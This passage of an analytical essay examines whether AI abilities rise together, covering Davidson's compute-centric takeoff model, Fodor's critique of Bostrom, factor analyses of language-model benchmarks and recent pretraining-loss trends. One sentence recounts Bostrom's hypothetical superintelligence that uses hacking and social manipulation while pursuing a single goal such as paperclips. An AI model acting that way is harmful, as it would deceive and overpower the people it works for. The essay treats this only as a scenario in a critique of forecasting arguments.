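That post, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), describes a report that Tom Davidson wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measures the gap in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that the later system needs 10,000 times as much as the earlier one, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

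Davidson then simulates how quickly the world would cover that distance with AI helping on the way, which gives him an answer to the objection from the Bitter Lesson. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and speeds up work on hardware, so computation gets cheaper and the next AI gets better. AI also helps improve the algorithms. With his best-guess settings, covering the distance takes about 12 years without AI's help and about 5 with it. When he draws the uncertain settings at random over many runs, the median falls to about 3 years, with one run in ten taking less than ten months and one in ten taking more than a decade. He expects superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

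Alexander quotes a sample calculation that shows how the number of AI workers might make up for the rising difficulty of research. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time AI matches human professionals, a doubling is assumed to be 100 times harder and to take 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the computing power that trained the AI could then run 100 million copies of it. Dividing 4 million researcher-years among 100 million copies gives a doubling in about two weeks, though the quoted estimate is a month. This result assumes that all the copies can work at the same time without waiting for one another or for chips.

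Alexander tried the interactive version of the model to see which settings would prevent an explosion. There was no explosion when extra workers added very little, or when tasks that AI could not do held up everything else, but he thought both settings conflicted with what economists observe. There was also none when he chose the "conservative" preset and put those two settings back to normal, and he couldn't find out why. So an explosion is likely in the model under Davidson's best guesses, but the model doesn't establish that one would happen under more cautious guesses. It also leaves out data, which was one of the commenters' main worries.

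Nothing in the model is called intelligence. Davidson says in his report for Open Philanthropy that the AI at the end could be one general system or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks the model fits the narrow ones better. A pluralist could accept that. But the model ranks every AI on one scale, effective compute, and assumes that a system higher on the scale can do more of the tasks. The LessWrong reader proposed something similar, with g in place of computation. If extra computation kept improving some abilities but not others, the 10,000-fold estimate would be badly wrong.

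### Bostrom's shifting meanings

Five years before Alexander's essay, James Fodor argued that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". His *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) is about *Superintelligence*, the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that did much to spread the idea of such an explosion. Fodor finds three meanings of "intelligence" in the book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people do, a single measurable quantity of general cognitive power, and skill at prediction and planning.

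Like Good, Bostrom reasons that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI, which treats intelligence as the ability to do human tasks. He then reasons that its intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to itself, which treats intelligence as a single quantity. Fodor thinks Bostrom cannot use both meanings. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there is no single variable to put into the equation for exponential growth. If it is a single quantity, a machine could have a lot of it and pass IQ tests but still be useless at designing AI. Fodor thinks Bostrom also switches meanings elsewhere in the book, relying on the broad meaning to give a machine talents such as hacking and social manipulation, and on a narrow one, skill at planning, to make it plausible that such a machine would want nothing but paperclips.

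The charge of ambiguity is fair, but the conclusion about growth is too strong. A reply beneath Fodor's post called the single quantity "a red herring", since an AI could make progress on several variables at once. The mathematics supports this. Let x be skill at writing software and y skill at choosing experiments, and suppose that each improves at a rate proportional to the other:

dx/dt = ky and dy/dt = kx.

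If x and y start equal, both grow exponentially, and this result doesn't require adding them together. But if nothing improves y, x gains the same amount every year and there is no explosion. Several abilities can therefore grow explosively together, provided each gets help from the others.

Alexander's account suggests how Bostrom could avoid the dilemma. Bostrom could define intelligence throughout as ability at human tasks, and add the empirical claim that abilities at those tasks, including designing AI, rise together. The variable that Fodor found missing could then be effective compute, which Davidson puts into equations.

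### A toy case

An invented example shows how much that claim matters. Suppose AI research depends on only two abilities, coding and choosing experiments, and a new system is 10 times better than the old one at coding but only 1.2 times better at choosing experiments. If the weaker ability limits the work, because good code for a pointless experiment is useless, research speeds up by a factor of 1.2. If output follows the geometric mean of the two abilities, research speeds up by a factor of √(10 × 1.2), or about 3.5.

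Economists have a formula that covers both cases and those in between. With equal weights, and a and b for the two improvements, the speed-up is

(½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ describes how well one ability can make up for a lack of the other. As ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as ρ becomes very negative it approaches the weaker ability alone. Davidson uses formulas of this kind for the tasks that go into research, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his value of ρ as −0.5. Applying that value to the two abilities here gives a speed-up of about 2.6.

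| How the abilities combine | Coding 10×, choice 1.2× | Coding 100×, choice 1.2× | Both 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker ability sets the pace | 1.2 | 1.2 | 10 |
| ρ = −0.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 3.5 | 11 | 10 |

When both abilities improve 10-fold, research speeds up 10-fold under every rule, so someone who believes that abilities rise together can ignore ρ. When the abilities improve by different amounts, ρ matters a great deal. A 100-fold improvement in coding barely speeds up research under one rule and speeds it up 11-fold under another. With ρ at −0.5, if the choice of experiments improves only 1.2-fold, even unlimited skill at coding cannot speed research up more than 4.8-fold.

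## What AI systems since 2023 show about whether abilities rise together

Hundreds of language models have now taken the same standard tests, or benchmarks. Researchers can therefore analyze the models' scores as Spearman analyzed people's, by finding how few factors would roughly reproduce them.

Early analyses disagreed about how many factors explain language models' test scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić's analysis of 591 models on 12 tests, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), attributed 65.6 percent of the variance (a measure of how much scores differ) to one general factor. But a single factor did not fit the scores well. When Ilić tried two,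 they correlated at 0.78, and his final analysis used a general factor and a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. Gould had described the same ambiguity in human tests, where several related factors can explain the scores in place of one general factor.

In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, three components captured about 97 percent of the variance in the benchmark scores of publicly available models. Within a family of models that differ mainly in size, these components rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. That fits the LessWrong reader's guess that computation is the equivalent of g in AI.

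More recent analyses mostly find one dominant factor. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among 17 benchmarks with enough models in common, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, almost the same as the 0.72 between the two halves of the SAT. The median was only a little lower for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) than for benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

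Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) goes further by looking for principal components, weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variance as possible. Three analyses from 2026 cover other sets of models: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and *One Capability or Many?* There is one main factor in each of the four analyses, though Epoch AI also found a second of borderline significance.

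| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | frontier models | 12 | 79.4% |

The 90 percent figure is the least reliable of these, because it comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks. In a wider set, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing code, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that was not among the five.

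### Why a strong first factor is to be expected

Most of these figures are higher than the share in people, where g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance on a given test. But the share depends heavily on which models are in the sample, so a higher figure doesn't mean that a language model has a more unified mind than a person.

Suppose that 12 tests measure 12 separate skills. A model's score on each test is the sum of the overall effort behind the model, meaning its computation and data, and something peculiar to that test. Let effort have variance V across the sample and let each peculiar part have variance 1. Any two tests then correlate at

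r = V/(V + 1),

and the first component explains (1 + 11r)/12 of the variance. If the sample runs from tiny old models to huge new ones, so that V is 4, r is 0.8 and the first component explains 82 percent. If all the models had similar budgets, so that V is ¼, r is 0.2 and the share drops to 27 percent. The skills are equally separate in both samples.

Real samples are closer to the first kind. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Shared training data also raises them. A lawyer and an engineer study different things, but developers train their models on much the same mixture of web text, so a model that learns more of it tends to improve at everything the mixture covers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) models each capability as w log n + ε to separate the effect of size from other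 influences, where n is the model's size, w is the effect of size and ε is the part size doesn't explain.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers work on each separately because customers want models that can do many things.

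The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. It gives high weights to tests of working as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. When the analyst showed it to a colleague, he or she said "it's Claude", meaning Anthropic's models, and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claudes. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

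But Alexander's argument doesn't require the deep world. He said that size, arrangement and data improve many abilities at once, which could be true even if developers have to supply the right data for each ability. The contingent world is a bigger problem for the intelligence explosion, because general improvement would continue only as long as people or AIs kept doing this work for each ability. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, accepts that one number cannot fully describe a model, since one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

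### Uneven profiles

Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted that AI would combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people make. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for such mistakes. (Its first author is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not Kevin Kelly.) It contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

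The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related versions of a prompt, they averaged 85.8 percent. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Each group of related prompts also started from one that at least one of five test models had failed at least once in four tries, so the exam is good for finding odd mistakes but gives little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

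Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. Vision also stood out in Epoch's second component, so two different methods suggest that it is partly separate from other abilities.

AI agents are also better at some AI research tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

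Neither result contradicts a strong general factor. A factor analysis measures whether the models that do better at one task also do better at another. If every model did poorly at vision, vision scores could still rise in step with the others. An uneven profile does make it harder to compare a machine with a person, but that is a separate problem. If the weak abilities stayed the same while the strong ones improved, that would count against Alexander. OpenAI's two time bands improved together, but they sort tasks by length. Success rates over time for each kind of task would be a better test. If the success rate on code for running models stayed at 25 percent while the rate on monitoring approached 100, the weaker ability could hold back the rest of the research, as it did in the toy case.

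### The gaps in GPT-4

Richardson's 2023 examples allow a small, different test, because GPT-4 lacked some abilities altogether. He mentioned long-term memory, the vision needed to build a house in Minecraft, and physical skill.

Memory has improved mainly through software around the model. In 2024 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory, which saves notes from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. Developers also greatly increased how much text a model can take in at once. Such a system can keep track of a client's case between meetings if it saves and retrieves the right notes, though the model's parameters don't change. This makes the practical gap much smaller, but a bigger GPT-4 without these additions would still have retained nothing about the client from one meeting to the next.

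In Minecraft, Voyager had to rely on written descriptions of its surroundings. Leading models now accept images, so a model in Voyager's place could look at its half-built house. Developers added image data and the components to process it, and larger models could then make better use of both. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that the gap in visual ability has narrowed a great deal but not closed.

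Physical skill has changed least of the three. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in 2025, adapts a general model to control robots, which shows that what a model learns from text and images can be of some use in controlling a body. But it also required robots and recordings of their movements, which enlarging a chatbot doesn't provide. A chatbot without a body still scores zero on the physical half of Richardson's football test.

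None of the three gaps closed through scaling alone. This is fairly consistent with the Bitter Lesson, since developers mostly added new inputs and let the model learn from them instead of writing rules for recognising a wall. But the factor analyses can't settle Richardson's objection, because their benchmarks cover many more subjects than the SAT but all run on computers, so they don't test physical abilities.

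### How much of the progress is scale

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by a different single number, their pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki wanted developers to base shared safety standards on this number. Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

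*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity is the exponential of loss and can be thought of as the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

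Steady scaling would not produce this. Under the usual scaling laws, loss depends on training computation C as

L = L₀ + aC^(−α),

where L₀ is a floor and a and α are positive constants. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that computation suddenly grew much faster, or that something besides computation improved.

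In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks it was both. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. This is a guess from public information. If it is right, much of the acceleration was postponed scaling, which would explain the sharp bend without AI having started to improve itself.

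Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much data and training recipes contribute. They trained models on different combinations of the published recipe and the public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tested, better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. That scale was tiny by industry standards, so the ratio might differ in the largest models. The result is easy to reconcile with Alexander's blob, which includes data and arrangement among its ingredients. It is harder to reconcile with Sutton's lesson, because some of the gain came from people finding better ways to select and filter text.

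Pretraining loss also misses a large part of recent progress, because developers train models further by reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models shows no similar acceleration until 2026. So two reasonable candidates for a single measure of AI ability give different dates for when progress sped up.

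This is still a general method that uses more computation, and it is closer than pretraining to the learning from experience that Sutton favours. But it could weaken the correlations that Alexander relies on. Text from the web includes law, chemistry and poetry, whereas practice requires tasks and a way to reward success at them. If practice at mathematics carries over to law, abilities will keep rising together. If it doesn't, developers will have to build exercises for each field, and Epoch AI notes that they already spend heavily on ones for particular industries.

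### Results that could still change minds

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists and pluralists draw opposite conclusions from the same results. When larger models improve smoothly at many tasks, realists see them converging on a universal way of being intelligent, while pluralists see developers getting better at optimising for their own tests. Pluralists also doubt sudden jumps in ability, because a pass mark can make gradual improvement look abrupt. Realists see GPT-4's weakness at long-term planning as a missing component that further training could supply, while pluralists see such weaknesses as signs of a basic mismatch between statistical pattern-matching and the way animals think with their bodies in particular surroundings.

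One of their pluralists is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who criticised claims that narrow successes are first steps towards general intelligence. Her examples include a 2019 post by Alexander about GPT-2. She borrowed the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.

Alexander doesn't fit neatly into realism or pluralism. Oldenburg and colleagues define realism as the view that one universal process constitutes intelligence and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Alexander accepts rough rankings but not the universal process, and Oldenburg and colleagues allow for such mixed positions. Evidence can count for or against his position because it depends on correlations between abilities. Test scores won't persuade a strict pluralist who thinks it is a mistake to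 compare different kinds of minds, and a strict realist can always attribute the next failure to engineering.

For people between those extremes, the most direct experiment would be to train copies of one model on a single skill and measure all the others. Improvement across many other skills would favour the deep world, while improvement only in the trained skill would favour the contingent one. A factor analysis of models with similar budgets and release dates would also help. If the first factor still explained three quarters of the variance, differences in scale could not account for it.

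Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task that was not in their training data, to see whether scores on it rise with general capability. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what that data contained, a problem Sutton had also complained about.
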